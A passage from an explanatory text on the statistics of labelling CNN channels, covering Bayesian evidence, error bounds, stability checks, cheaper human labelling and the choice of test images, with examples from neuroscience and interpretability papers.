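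How much this counts against a channel depends on what it is supposed to detect. About 17% of ImageNet's images contain a human face, so a perfect face detector's images at the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles would all contain one, and a viewer who had seen nine faces should do well on all of them. Buses are much rarer, so a perfect bus detector's image at the 99th percentile would probably contain no bus, and the viewer's failure would not show a flaw in the channel. But Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations tail off smoothly, without a separate peak for the strongest images, so perfect detectors of rare things probably don't explain most of the fall.

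They also tested whether the look of an activation map predicts how well people understand a unit. They expected units to be easier to understand if the map had one clear peak or if activations were sparse, since a sparse unit might respond to one very particular feature. Neither property was reliably related to the viewers' scores. The tidy patch on channel 151's map is therefore no reason to trust our interpretation of that channel more than our interpretation of any other.

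Despite these limits, there are good reasons to use both displays. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that running their viewer experiment on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about 25,000 US dollars, whereas a computer can produce the displays for every unit automatically. Viewers who see the displays predict a channel's strongest responses far better than viewers who don't. The displays also make it easier to think of labels to test, which is hard to do from 1,728 weights. Yosinski and colleagues recommend using the synthetic images together with the live view, and the case of channel 2 supports this advice.

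## How confidence grows as more images are tested

Under our illustrative numbers, channel 151 had a 20% chance of being a face detector after one portrait. A second portrait with a patch on the face multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratios as the first: 45 for faces against something unrelated, 1.125 for faces against skin, and 1 for faces against head and shoulders.

| Images so far | Faces | Skin | Head and shoulders | Something unrelated |
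|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 portrait | 20% | 18% | 20% | 43% |
| 2 portraits | 35% | 28% | 35% | 2% |
| 10 portraits | 43% | 13% | 43% | under 0.01% |
| 10 portraits and a bare hand | 48% | 3% | 48% | under 0.01% |

Ten portraits nearly rule out the possibility that the channel detects something unrelated, but they favour faces over skin by only 3.2 to 1. Adding more portraits can't raise the probability of "faces" above 50%, because a channel that detects heads and shoulders would respond to them just as often.

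The last row adds a photograph of a bare hand, on which the channel stays silent. We assume a channel would stay silent on the hand with probability 0.95 if it detects faces or heads on shoulders, and 0.2 if it detects skin. The silence therefore favours faces over skin by a factor of 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, about as much as 13 more portraits would. These probabilities are guesses, but even if a skin channel missed the hand 40% of the time, the hand would still provide as much evidence as about seven portraits.

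A face channel has a 0.1 chance of not activating on a portrait, and a skin channel has a 0.2 chance, so one portrait with no activation halves the odds that the channel detects faces rather than skin. This cancels the gain from about six portraits that do produce a patch of activation.

The factor of 45 is probably too high for the second portrait. "Something unrelated" includes channels that detect fine detail. These are much more likely than most to produce a patch on the first portrait, so they are among the more likely candidates once we have seen it. If the second portrait also has a blurred wall behind the face, such a channel will produce a patch again, and we will learn little from it. The factor stays near 45 only if the portraits differ in everything except the face.

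### When no errors turn up

Comparing explanations doesn't tell us how often a channel makes mistakes. For that we can show it n images without faces, picked at random, and count the false alarms. Suppose there are none. If the false-alarm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. We can find the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of the n images tested produces a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is the rate p that would produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time. For 10 images, p is 26%. For larger n, it is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

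The table shows what the bound means for precision, assuming that the channel has a hit rate of 90%.

| Silent images without the concept | Upper bound on the false-alarm rate | Lowest precision if 5% of images show the concept | Lowest precision if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% | 61% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 83% | 8% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 95% | 26% |

If a channel does not activate on any of 100 random images without a face, its false-alarm rate could still be 3%. Our invented channel has that rate, and 39% of the images that activated it had no face in them. If the target is as rare as a single ImageNet class, most of a channel's activations could be false alarms even if none of 1,200 images without the target activated it.

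The procedure used to calculate the bound sets it too low at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3%, because that probability would also depend on a prior. With one false alarm in n images, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it rises to about 6.3/n. One false alarm in 100 images is therefore compatible with a rate of almost 5%.

The same formula applies to missed faces. If a channel responds to ten out of ten randomly chosen faces, its hit rate could still be as low as 74%. We can't use the formula on channel 151's top nine images, because the Toolbox selected them for their strong responses.

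### Ninety pictures and a human neuron

Neuroscientists who record from people's brains have to draw conclusions from few pictures, because a session with a patient may last only half an hour. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, in eight people with epilepsy. Doctors had implanted the electrodes to find where the patients' seizures began.

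In a screening session, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, and noted which produced a response. In a later session, they showed a new set of about 89 pictures, which included three to eight different views of each person, building, animal or object that had produced a response. They used one set of pictures to suggest a label and another to test it, which nobody did for channel 151.

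One unit (a single neuron, or a few whose recorded signals can't be separated) responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. It showed no significant response to the other 80 pictures, including some of her with Brad Pitt. To check that this wasn't chance, the researchers picked 99 random sets of seven pictures from the same session. The unit's responses separated the seven Aniston photographs from the rest better than they separated any of the random sets.

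By the rule of three, a unit that didn't respond to 80 pictures could still respond to up to 3.7% of other things. If a person can recognise 10,000 things, that is about 370 of them. This estimate is rough because the pictures weren't a random sample of what the patient knew. The unit did turn out to be less selective than it had seemed. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, who acted with Aniston in *Friends*.

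Quian Quiroga and colleagues declined to conclude that single neurons stand for single things, because some of their units responded to two different people and the pictures covered a tiny part of what a person can see. They also argued that finding so many responses with so few pictures made the idea doubtful. If each unit responded to only one of 10,000 things, 94 pictures would include the right one less than 1% of the time. Yet 132 of the 993 units, or 13%, responded to at least one picture. The researchers had picked some pictures after interviewing the patients, which probably raised the number of responses, but is unlikely to have raised it 13-fold.

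Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this argument into an estimate. They wanted to know a, the share of all the things a person can recognise that activate a given neuron. They began with a prior in which every value of a between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If a neuron responds to r of S pictures, Bayes' rule then gives a posterior proportional to

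aʳ × (1 − a)ˢ⁻ʳ

This curve peaks at r/S, and its mean is (r + 1)/(S + 2). If a neuron responds to none of the 88 pictures in a typical session, the curve peaks at zero, but its mean is 1/90, or 1.1%.

Forty neurons that all stay silent on the same pictures suggest a much lower value of a, the fraction of objects a neuron responds to, than one silent neuron does. Waydo and colleagues therefore assumed that all neurons share the same a, and calculated one curve per session from the number of pictures that activated at least one neuron. Using 1,425 units from 34 sessions, they concluded that a most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. With their stricter threshold for a response, the mean was 0.54%. In someone who can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron would then respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them, even though a neuron that responded at all in a session would typically have responded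 to only one or two pictures.

A laxer threshold more than doubles the mean estimate, to 1.2%. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the neurons are alike, which fits the data less well than Waydo and colleagues suggest. If *a* is 0.54%, their model predicts that about 16 of the 42 units in a typical session will respond, to about 18 pictures between them. They found eight responding units and 16 pictures. Half as many units as predicted responded to nearly as many pictures, so some neurons are probably much less selective than others. When the researchers left out half of the unresponsive units, the mean rose to 0.9%.

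They nevertheless regard their figures as an upper bound, because the patients knew many of the people and places in the pictures and electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. They also mention that the neurons might signal whether something is familiar rather than what it is. *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), a later paper, mainly concludes that the coding is sparse but does not rely on "grandmother cells". A grandmother cell is a neuron that responds to only one person or thing.

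A lack of response is as hard to interpret as a response. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* found 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and points out that any of the unresponsive units might have done the same if the set had included the right picture. Similarly, a conv5 channel that doesn't activate on webcam input may detect something that nobody has held up to the camera.

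With more pictures of each kind of thing, researchers can test predictions on new examples. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients, using ten pictures from each of ten categories. A program trained to identify the category from the activity of many neurons also succeeded on pictures it had not been trained on. Ten pictures per category are still very few for judging a single neuron, because a neuron that responded to all ten could fail to respond to a quarter of the category.

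### Choosing the best of a thousand labels

A network can process a million images, so samples can be very large. But researchers also use programs to search long lists of labels for the one that best fits a channel. Some labels will score too high by luck, and the program will tend to pick those.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng deal with this problem in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They calculate how far a label's score on a probing dataset can be from its true score, meaning the score it would get on unlimited images from the same source. The simplest case is accuracy, the share of images on which the label is right about whether the channel is active. For n independent images, Hoeffding's inequality states that

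P(observed accuracy is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

If we accept a chance δ of being wrong, we can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for the margin of error:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 100 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.69/200) = 0.14, or 14%. This is much wider than the 3% from the rule of three, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any true accuracy, including values near 50%, where chance has the largest effect. The rule of three applies only when there are no errors in the sample.

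If the program compares 1,000 labels, the margin must be wider than for one label, because we want all 1,000 scores to be within it at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one score is outside the margin is no larger than the sum of the separate chances. So we allow each label a chance of 0.05/1,000, as in the Bonferroni correction. The margin becomes √(10.6/(2n)), which is 0.23 for 100 images, 0.073 for 1,000 and 0.023 for 10,000.

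Searching 1,000 labels takes nearly three times as many images as testing one, and searching a million would take less than five times as many, because the number of images needed grows only logarithmically with the number of labels. By contrast, cutting the estimate's margin of error to a tenth takes 100 times as many images.

The chosen label's score may be overestimated by ε and the best label's score underestimated by ε, so the chosen label's true score can be up to 2ε below the best. That gap could be as large as 0.46 with 100 images and 0.046 with 10,000. Testing more images only helps find the best label on the list, not a better one that is missing from it.

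Other scores use only some of the images. The hit rate, for example, uses only those that show the concept. The table shows the results of applying the formulas of Yan and his co-authors to our invented channel, with its 10,000 images and 500 faces, and to a list of 1,000 labels.

| Score | Images that count | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All 10,000 | 0.023 |
| Overlap | 785 that show a face, activate the channel or both | 0.082 |
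| Precision | 735 that activate the channel | 0.085 |
| Hit rate | 500 that show a face | 0.10 |

If only ten of the 10,000 images showed the concept, the margin for the hit rate would be 0.73, making the guarantee almost useless. Rare concepts therefore need many more images, or a dataset with extra examples of them.

Yan's group checked the theory with simulated channels. In one setting, the channel was active on 5% of images, the concept appeared in 5%, and the two coincided in 3%. In the other, the concept appeared in one image in 1,000. For each dataset size, they generated 1,000 random datasets and recorded the 95th percentile of the error. Accuracy had the smallest errors in both settings. For the rare concept, the hit rate was much less reliable than precision or overlap.

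The result for precision and overlap is good in absolute terms, but in the rare setting their true values are only about 0.018, so an error of 0.01 is more than half the true value.

We can measure accuracy precisely with few images, but it hardly shows whether the label is right. In the rare setting, a channel that never responded would have an accuracy of 99.9%, while the simulated channel, which finds 90% of the examples, has 95%. Deleting half of the correct labels lowers that 95% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Accuracy also isn't one of the five metrics that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks, which test whether a score falls when labels are missing or wrong. Overlap is worth measuring instead, even though it takes more images.

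In another simulation, a program chose among 1,000 labels for concepts that appeared in anywhere from one in 10,000 images to one in ten. As the theory predicts, the gap between the chosen label and the best one shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of images tested. The researchers also labelled real channels using between 100 and 50,000 images. One channel was labelled "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", depending on how many images they used.

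### How stable a label is

When only one dataset is available, the bootstrap can imitate the effect of collecting others. A program draws 10,000 images at random from the original 10,000, putting each one back before the next draw. Some images appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The program finds the channel's best label on this new dataset and repeats the procedure, say, 100 times. If the best label is "face" 60 times, "skin" 37 times and "hat" three times, the choice between face and skin is close.

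Yan and his co-authors turn these counts into a set of labels, starting with the most frequent and adding others until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. In our example the set would be "face" and "skin". The program needs to calculate the activations only once, so for one network, 100 repetitions added only about 30% to the running time.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* applied the method to Network Dissection, which scores channels by their overlap with labelled pixels. In ResNet-50, a channel's most frequent label was chosen in 79% of the runs on average. In ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, the figure was only 28%, and it took about seven labels to cover 90% of the runs. Many published lists of detectors hide this uncertainty because they give only one label per channel.

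They also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. The proof assumes that the right label is on the list and that its true score is higher than every other label's by a fixed amount. It also treats the 100 runs as independent experiments, although they all reuse the same images. The real probability may therefore be lower than the stated limit.

Resampling reuses the same images, so if none of the 10,000 pictures shows a bare hand, none of the resampled datasets will either. A label can come first in all 100 runs and still be wrong, so the runs are useful mainly as a warning when the top label changes between them.

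### Labelling fewer images

Large samples are expensive when people have to judge whether each image shows the concept. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking one label for one unit on all of ImageNet's validation images, with three people rating each image, would cost about 600 US dollars. Labelling a small random sample is cheaper, but it often misses rare concepts entirely. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing no examples of it.

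Their remedy is importance sampling, which picks the more informative images and then corrects for the bias this introduces. Our invented channel, for example, is active on 735 of the 10,000 images and silent on 9,265. Suppose that people label 100 of the active images and find 61 faces, and label 200 of the silent ones and find one face. Each labelled active image stands for 7.35 images, and each labelled silent one for about 46. The estimated number of faces is therefore 61 × 7.35 + 1 × 46, or about 494, close to the true 500. Without the correction, we would have estimated that 21% of the images show faces (62 of 300), when the true share is 5%.

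Some published studies of language models score a label on a mixture of the strongest examples and random ones without applying the correction. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this biased sampling makes even correlation fail their sanity checks.

In our example, the estimate of how many faces the channel misses depends on a single picture. If two of the 200 silent images had contained faces, the estimate would have doubled. It would help to know which silent images probably contain a face. In the crowdsourcing study, the researchers got this information from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image. They sampled an image more often if the unit's activation and the SigLIP score together suggested that the image would strongly affect the correlation. They needed about one-thirtieth as many images as random sampling to reach the same error.

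People who label images also make mistakes. For five units with clear concepts such as "lizard", workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. These errors matter most when the concept is rare. If 50 of 50,000 images show the concept, one rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

Majority voting reduces such errors but ignores how rare the concept is. Suppose that 1% of images show the concept, and two of three raters say that a particular image does. A majority vote counts it as an example. By Bayes' rule, the probability is

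0.01 × 0.87² × 0.13 / (0.01 × 0.87² × 0.13 + 0.99 × 0.13² × 0.87) = 6%

Even with three out of three, the probability is only 75%. The researchers used these probabilities in place of votes, with SigLIP's guess for each image as the prior. This reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. Together with importance sampling, it cut the study's cost from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

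They checked 1,000 labels, which five labelling methods had produced for 200 units in two networks. The best method's labels had an average correlation of only about 0.19 with the units' activations. The label for our invented face channel would have a correlation of 0.73, counting the channel only as active or inactive. Rater errors probably lowered the measured correlations somewhat, but most of these labels seem to describe their units poorly.

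The comparison may be circular, because the winning method also uses SigLIP to find its labels. But when the researchers replaced SigLIP's estimates with the same 1% prior for every image, that method still came first in both networks.

### What the bounds assume

All these calculations can give false confidence if their assumptions fail. One assumption is that we chose the label, or at least the list of labels, before seeing the test images. The union bound covers a program that tries every label on a fixed list, but not a person who looks at the top nine images and thinks of a description that fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend testing a label on images that weren't used to find it.

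*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests labels on synthetic pictures. The method proposes labels from a unit's 20 strongest images, has an image generator draw each label, and counts how often the new pictures strongly activate the unit. For one unit in ResNet-18, the method proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the beards strongly activated the unit 26% of the time, compared with 98% for pictures of the coats. In ResNet-50, pictures generated from the labels of six earlier methods strongly activated the units between 45% and 58% of the time on average, compared with 86% for the new method.

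The first set of figures gives good reason to distrust untested labels. The 86% is less impressive than it looks because the method discards labels that fail the test. The test also measures only the hit rate, so a channel that responds to all faces would easily pass with the label "bearded faces".

The rule of three also assumes that the images are independent. A webcam that records 30 frames per second produces 300 frames in ten seconds, but if nothing in the room moves, they all show the same scene. If the channel stays silent on all of them, the rule would put the false-alarm rate below 1%, even though we have tested only one scene. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 30 scenes of ten frames each and a correlation of 0.9, the 300 frames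 count as about 33 independent images, and the bound is roughly 9% instead of 1%.

Photographs in a dataset can cause the same problem if several come from one event or one photographer. If near-duplicates are used both to find a label and to test it, the test doesn't provide new evidence, even though the files are different. Pixels are an extreme case because neighbouring ones usually belong to the same object. Network Dissection computes its overlap from millions of pixels, but the number of different scenes is a much better guide to how certain the score is.

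The bounds also hold only for images from the same source as the test images, and a different source can change a unit's label. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 units of a scene-recognition network twice, once with the 19,733 images of the ADE20k dataset and once with the 10,103 images of Pascal. The two labels were very different for 60 of the units. One unit's label changed from "pool table" with ADE20k to "horse" with Pascal. Another's changed from "tent", with an overlap of 0.042, to "bus", with an overlap of 0.279.

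These datasets are large, so chance alone is unlikely to explain so many disagreements. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different contents are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images but in only 0.5% of ADE20k's. A channel with a 90% hit rate and a 3% false-alarm rate for dogs would have a precision of 80% on Pascal and 13% on ADE20k. The false-alarm rate could also differ between datasets, since it depends on what else the images show.

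Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. For channel 151 that would be ImageNet, or new photographs collected in the same way. This is sensible if we want to know what the channel learned in training. To learn whether it will find faces in front of a webcam, we need to sample webcam scenes, because a bound from 10,000 ImageNet photographs doesn't apply to them.

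## Choosing images that separate rival explanations

In our example, ten portraits left "faces" and "head and shoulders" equally likely for channel 151. One photograph of the back of someone's head could separate them, because a head-and-shoulders channel should respond to it and a face channel should not. To find such pictures, we can write down what each explanation predicts and choose images for which the predictions differ.

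### A table of predictions

The table covers five explanations and eight pictures. A question mark means that the explanation makes no firm prediction. The predictions assume that the back of the head shows dark hair above a coat, the cartoon is a black-and-white drawing without shoulders, the lion is in close-up, a black bar covers the eyes, the whole portrait is upside down, and the mannequin wears clothes.

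| The channel detects | Bare hand | Back of a head | Clock | Cartoon face | Lion's face | Face with covered eyes | Upside-down face | Headless mannequin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | no | no | no | yes | ? | ? | ? | no |
| Skin | yes | no | no | no | ? | yes | yes | no |
| Round shapes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Eyes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
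| Head and shoulders | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | ? |
| Pairs separated | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The bottom row shows how many of the ten pairs of explanations have a "yes" for one and a "no" for the other. The back of a head and the cartoon each separate six pairs, so either is a good first choice. The mannequin separates none, but a response to it would be surprising and useful because it would suggest that the channel detects shoulders.

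The best next picture depends on the results so far. Suppose, again only for illustration, that all five explanations start with a 20% probability, and that "yes" means a 90% chance of a response, "no" means 10% and "?" means 50%.

| Result, added to those above it | Faces | Skin | Round shapes | Eyes | Head and shoulders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the cartoon | 31% | 3% | 31% | 31% | 3% |
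| Silent on the back of a head | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 1% |
| Responds to the face with covered eyes | 62% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 1% |
| Silent on the bare hand | 69% | 2% | 14% | 14% | 2% |
| Silent on the clock | 79% | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |

After two pictures, only faces and eyes are still likely, so we need a picture that separates them, such as the face with covered eyes. A response to it would favour faces over eyes by 5 to 1, but it would also make skin and round shapes more likely again, so we show the hand and the clock next. If we had shown five more ordinary portraits instead, all five explanations would have stayed at about 20%.

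The 79% figure is valid only if one of the five explanations is right and one hand is representative of all hands. A skin channel might miss a hand that is much smaller than the faces it responds to, so we should use several hands, about as large as the faces and in the same part of the picture. We should also fill in the table before looking at any activation maps. Otherwise, if a face channel responds to a clock, it is easy to decide afterwards that it was bound to, because clocks have "faces".

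Channel 151 has already responded to a lion in one of these tests. This counts against the head-and-shoulders explanation, but less clearly against the skin explanation, because a lion's fur is close in colour to some skin.

### Edits that change one property

A hand differs from a portrait in many ways besides lacking a face. We can edit the portrait to change one property and keep most of the others, but every edit introduces an artefact that may affect the channel. A control edit introduces the same artefact without changing the property we want to test.

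| Edit | What it tests | Possible artefact | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Whether the channel needs skin colour | The network learned mostly from colour photographs, so its early colour filters receive unusual input | Greyscale pictures of other things, shown to channels that detect them |
| Blur | Whether it needs fine detail | Weaker edges everywhere, including the outline of the head | Blur only the background |
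| Covering the eyes | Whether it needs eyes | The bar adds straight edges and corners | The same bar across the cheeks or the wall |
| Scrambling the parts | Whether it needs the arrangement of a face | Seams between the pieces, and parts that leave the cell's receptive field | Cut along the same lines, but put the pieces back in place |
| Pasting the face onto a new background | Whether it needs the original surroundings | A cut-out edge, mismatched lighting and a slight shift in position | Paste the face back onto its own background |

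For example, suppose the channel's activation is 40 on the original portrait, 12 with a bar over the eyes and 34 with the same bar across the cheeks. The bar lowers the activation by 28 over the eyes but by only 6 over the cheeks, so we can attribute roughly 22 of the 28 to covering the eyes.

A response that survives an edit is easier to interpret than one that disappears. If the channel still responds to a greyscale portrait, it doesn't need skin colour to respond to that face. If it stops responding, the cause could be the missing colour or the fact that the edit made the picture unusual. Even if the channel responds to the greyscale portrait, skin colour alone might also activate it, so we also need pictures of skin without a face, such as the hand.

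Even slight damage to a picture can affect activations. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, tested this with 793 photographs and the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a scene-recognition network. They counted a response as strong if it reached 80% of the unit's highest activation across the photographs. On average, 0.80 units per photograph responded strongly, and only 0.48 of these still did after moderate JPEG compression.

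Some of this drop comes from how the responses were chosen. If a response is barely above a threshold, almost any change to the picture can push it below. For units whose label matched an object in the photograph, compression slightly raised the average activation. Comparing average activations over many edited pictures is therefore better than counting how many responses cross a threshold.

### Contrastive images

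We can let a program search for pictures such as the back of a head instead of thinking them up ourselves. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) takes the 30 images that most strongly activate a unit and pairs each with a contrastive image, which is the most similar image in the dataset that activates the unit less than average. It measures similarity with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. Pictures and phrases with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

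Their introductory example is a unit that detects cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the unit's top images show cats, and a program given only those images may label the unit "cat". The contrastive images show cats without cartons, which suggests that the unit responds to the carton rather than the cat.

The projection step in the method's name turns this idea into a calculation. If p is the embedding of a strongly activating image and c is that of its contrastive image, both scaled to length 1, the adjusted embedding is

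v = p − γ × (p · c) × c

Here p · c measures how similar the two images are, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of their shared content to remove. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for "carton" and one for "cat". A cat in a carton might be (0.6, 0.8), and a cat on its own (0, 1). Before the adjustment, "cat" scores higher. The similarity is 0.8, so γ = 1 gives (0.6, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.6, 0), and γ = 0.5 gives (0.6, 0.4). In both cases "carton" now scores higher.

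The program adds up the adjusted embeddings, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and chooses the phrase that best matches the total. For one real unit, the other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider", because nearly all the top images showed a spider. The new method chose "spider web". Pictures generated from that label activated the unit strongly, while those from the spider labels did not. The unit's fifth-strongest image, which shows a web without a spider, also supports the new label.

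The idea of using contrastive images this way comes from FALCON, an earlier method that works with words. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, find captions for a unit's top images and extract the most common words. They then delete any word that also describes images on which the unit responds weakly but the rest of the layer responds similarly. For one unit, this removed "dog" and "white" and left "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". (A komondor is a dog with a corded coat.)

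FALCON needs more than ten strongly activating images per unit, and only about 20% of units had that many. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates labelling methods, reports that FALCON could be used only on layers 2 to 4 of ResNet-18. Bouanani and colleagues also object that FALCON either deletes a word or keeps it, although a concept may be partly relevant.

They compared their method with three others on 200 units in each of four networks, using three measures:

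- Activation on generated pictures. An image generator draws the label, and the score is the unit's average activation on those pictures, as a share of its highest activation on the probing dataset.
- Separation from random photographs, the chance that a picture generated from the label activates the unit more than a random photograph does. Guessing would give 0.5.
- Correlation on real photographs between the unit's activation and how well the label fits each picture, as estimated by SigLIP.

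The table shows averages over the four networks when all methods chose from the same standard list of labels.

| Method | Activation on generated pictures | Separation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 41% | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| SemanticLens, the method it extends | 36% | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Linear Explanations | 37% | 0.87 | 0.28 |

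When two further tests with longer lists of labels are included, the paper reports relative gains on the first measure of 14% over SemanticLens, 6% over CLIP-Dissect and 11% over Linear Explanations. The 14% gain is a rise from about 38% to 43% of the highest activation.

The new method did best on the measure that uses only generated pictures. On real photographs, it barely improved on SemanticLens and did worse than Linear Explanations. Linear Explanations also came first by a wide margin in the crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues (another version is titled *Beyond Top Activations*, 2025). Bouanani and colleagues point out that Linear Explanations is trained on a unit's whole range of activations, which suits the correlation measure. The whole range is also what matters for a detector.

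Contrastive images also helped a vision-language model, a program that describes pictures in words, generate labels. When it was given only nine strong images per unit, its 600 labels included 390 different ones. Adding nine contrastive images per unit raised that to 529. For one unit, the strong images showed women in various settings and the contrastive ones showed mostly men, and the new labels consistently mentioned women. The labels' correlation with activations improved significantly for all but one of the models tested, by up to 18%.

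Sometimes the projection removes too much. For a unit that responded to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat. The method removed what they had in common, including being animals, and chose the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

A similar problem arose with photographs of skin lesions, where the average similarity between the strong and contrastive images was 0.96. With γ = 1, this similarity leaves only √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28 of the embedding's length, and much of that may be irrelevant detail. With eight diagnoses as labels, the method's correlation was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for SemanticLens.

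For channel 151, the search might pair a portrait with a picture of someone seen from behind, which would help to show whether the channel detects faces or heads on shoulders. It would be less likely to find a bare hand, because a hand is not very similar to a portrait. The program also uses the contrastive images to choose the label, so we still need new images to test that label.

### Labels tested on fresh photographs

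In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) studied 64 units near the output of a network trained to recognise ten kinds of scene. For each unit, they selected two groups from 1,370 images: those that produced at least 80% of its highest activation and those that produced at most 20%. A program then searched about two million categories from Wikipedia for a label that fitted the first group but not the second. They tested each label on photographs from a new source.

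The labels fitted these images almost perfectly, with scores above 0.96 out of 1 for every unit that responded. The researchers then searched Google Images for each label and showed the results to the network. They confirmed only 20 of the 50 labels, counting a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the unit to at least 80% of its highest activation.

Unit 62 had the label "sideboard", with a score of 0.991. But only 21% of 100 new pictures of sideboards activated the unit, compared with 30% of the pictures for other labels. The program's second choice was also "sideboard", and about 22% of the pictures activated the unit. Its third choice was "buffet", which passed with 84% of 61 pictures, compared with 33% of the others. The unit also activated for 14 of the 15 buffet pictures that the researchers had set aside for a final check.

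The final check makes it unlikely that "buffet" passed only because it was the third attempt, but what the unit detects is less clear. A buffet can be a piece of furniture much like a sideboard, or a meal laid out on a table. If Google returned mostly pictures of food, the unit may respond to dishes or tablecloths. Someone would need to look at the pictures and test the two meanings separately.

The 80% criterion measures only the hit rate. The label "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway) passed with a hit rate of 96%, but the same unit was also active on 85% of the pictures for other labels, so its informedness is only 0.11. The label "open fireplace, coffee table" is much better. Its unit had a hit rate of 89% and was active on only 16% of the other pictures, so its informedness is 0.72.

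The published figures also conflict with the stated threshold. For the unit labelled "crosswalk", Dalal and colleagues report that 43 of 47 test pictures produced an activation of at least 8.72, but that the median over those 47 pictures was 4.13. If the first figure were right, the median would be at least 8.72. The percentages probably include much weaker responses, so a label may be called "confirmed" on weaker evidence than the criterion requires.

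The other pictures were just the search results for other units' labels. "Road" is an obvious rival explanation for the crosswalk unit. Some pictures that activated the unit came from searches for central reservations or roads with cars, and the researchers suspect that other parts of the road triggered the response. Pictures of roads with and without crosswalks would test this directly.

### Programs that run their own experiments

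An automated test can have the same weakness if it compares a unit's top images only with random ones. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model up to five of a feature's strongest examples and asks for a one-sentence description. The model then receives a new mix of held-out strong examples and random ones, and judges which fit the description. The system scores these judgements with F1. In early results, adding heatmaps of the network's attention typically raised this score by about 0.2.

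Suppose we tested channel 151 this way with ten portraits and ten random pictures of kitchens and buses. Both "face" and "bare skin" would fit all the portraits and none of the other pictures, so both would have an F1 of 1. If we replaced five of the random pictures with pictures of hands that didn't activate the channel, "face" would still score 1, but "bare skin" would drop to 0.8.

An automated experimenter can choose or make such pictures itself. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, a vision-language model with a set of software tools. According to the project's MIT CSAIL web page, MAIA proposes an explanation, runs an experiment and uses the results to revise the explanation, repeating this until it can answer the user's question. Some of its tools generate new pictures or edit existing ones. For channel 151, it could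 generate a portrait, remove the face and measure the activation again.

MAIA's descriptions of units were about as good as those of human experts who ran their own experiments. Some of the tested units were artificial. The researchers built these from a program that finds named concepts in pictures, so they knew the right answers. Such units are a good test of whether an agent can find a known answer, but they always detect something with a name, and real channels may not. For a real channel, MAIA and the experts could also agree because both missed the same rival explanation.

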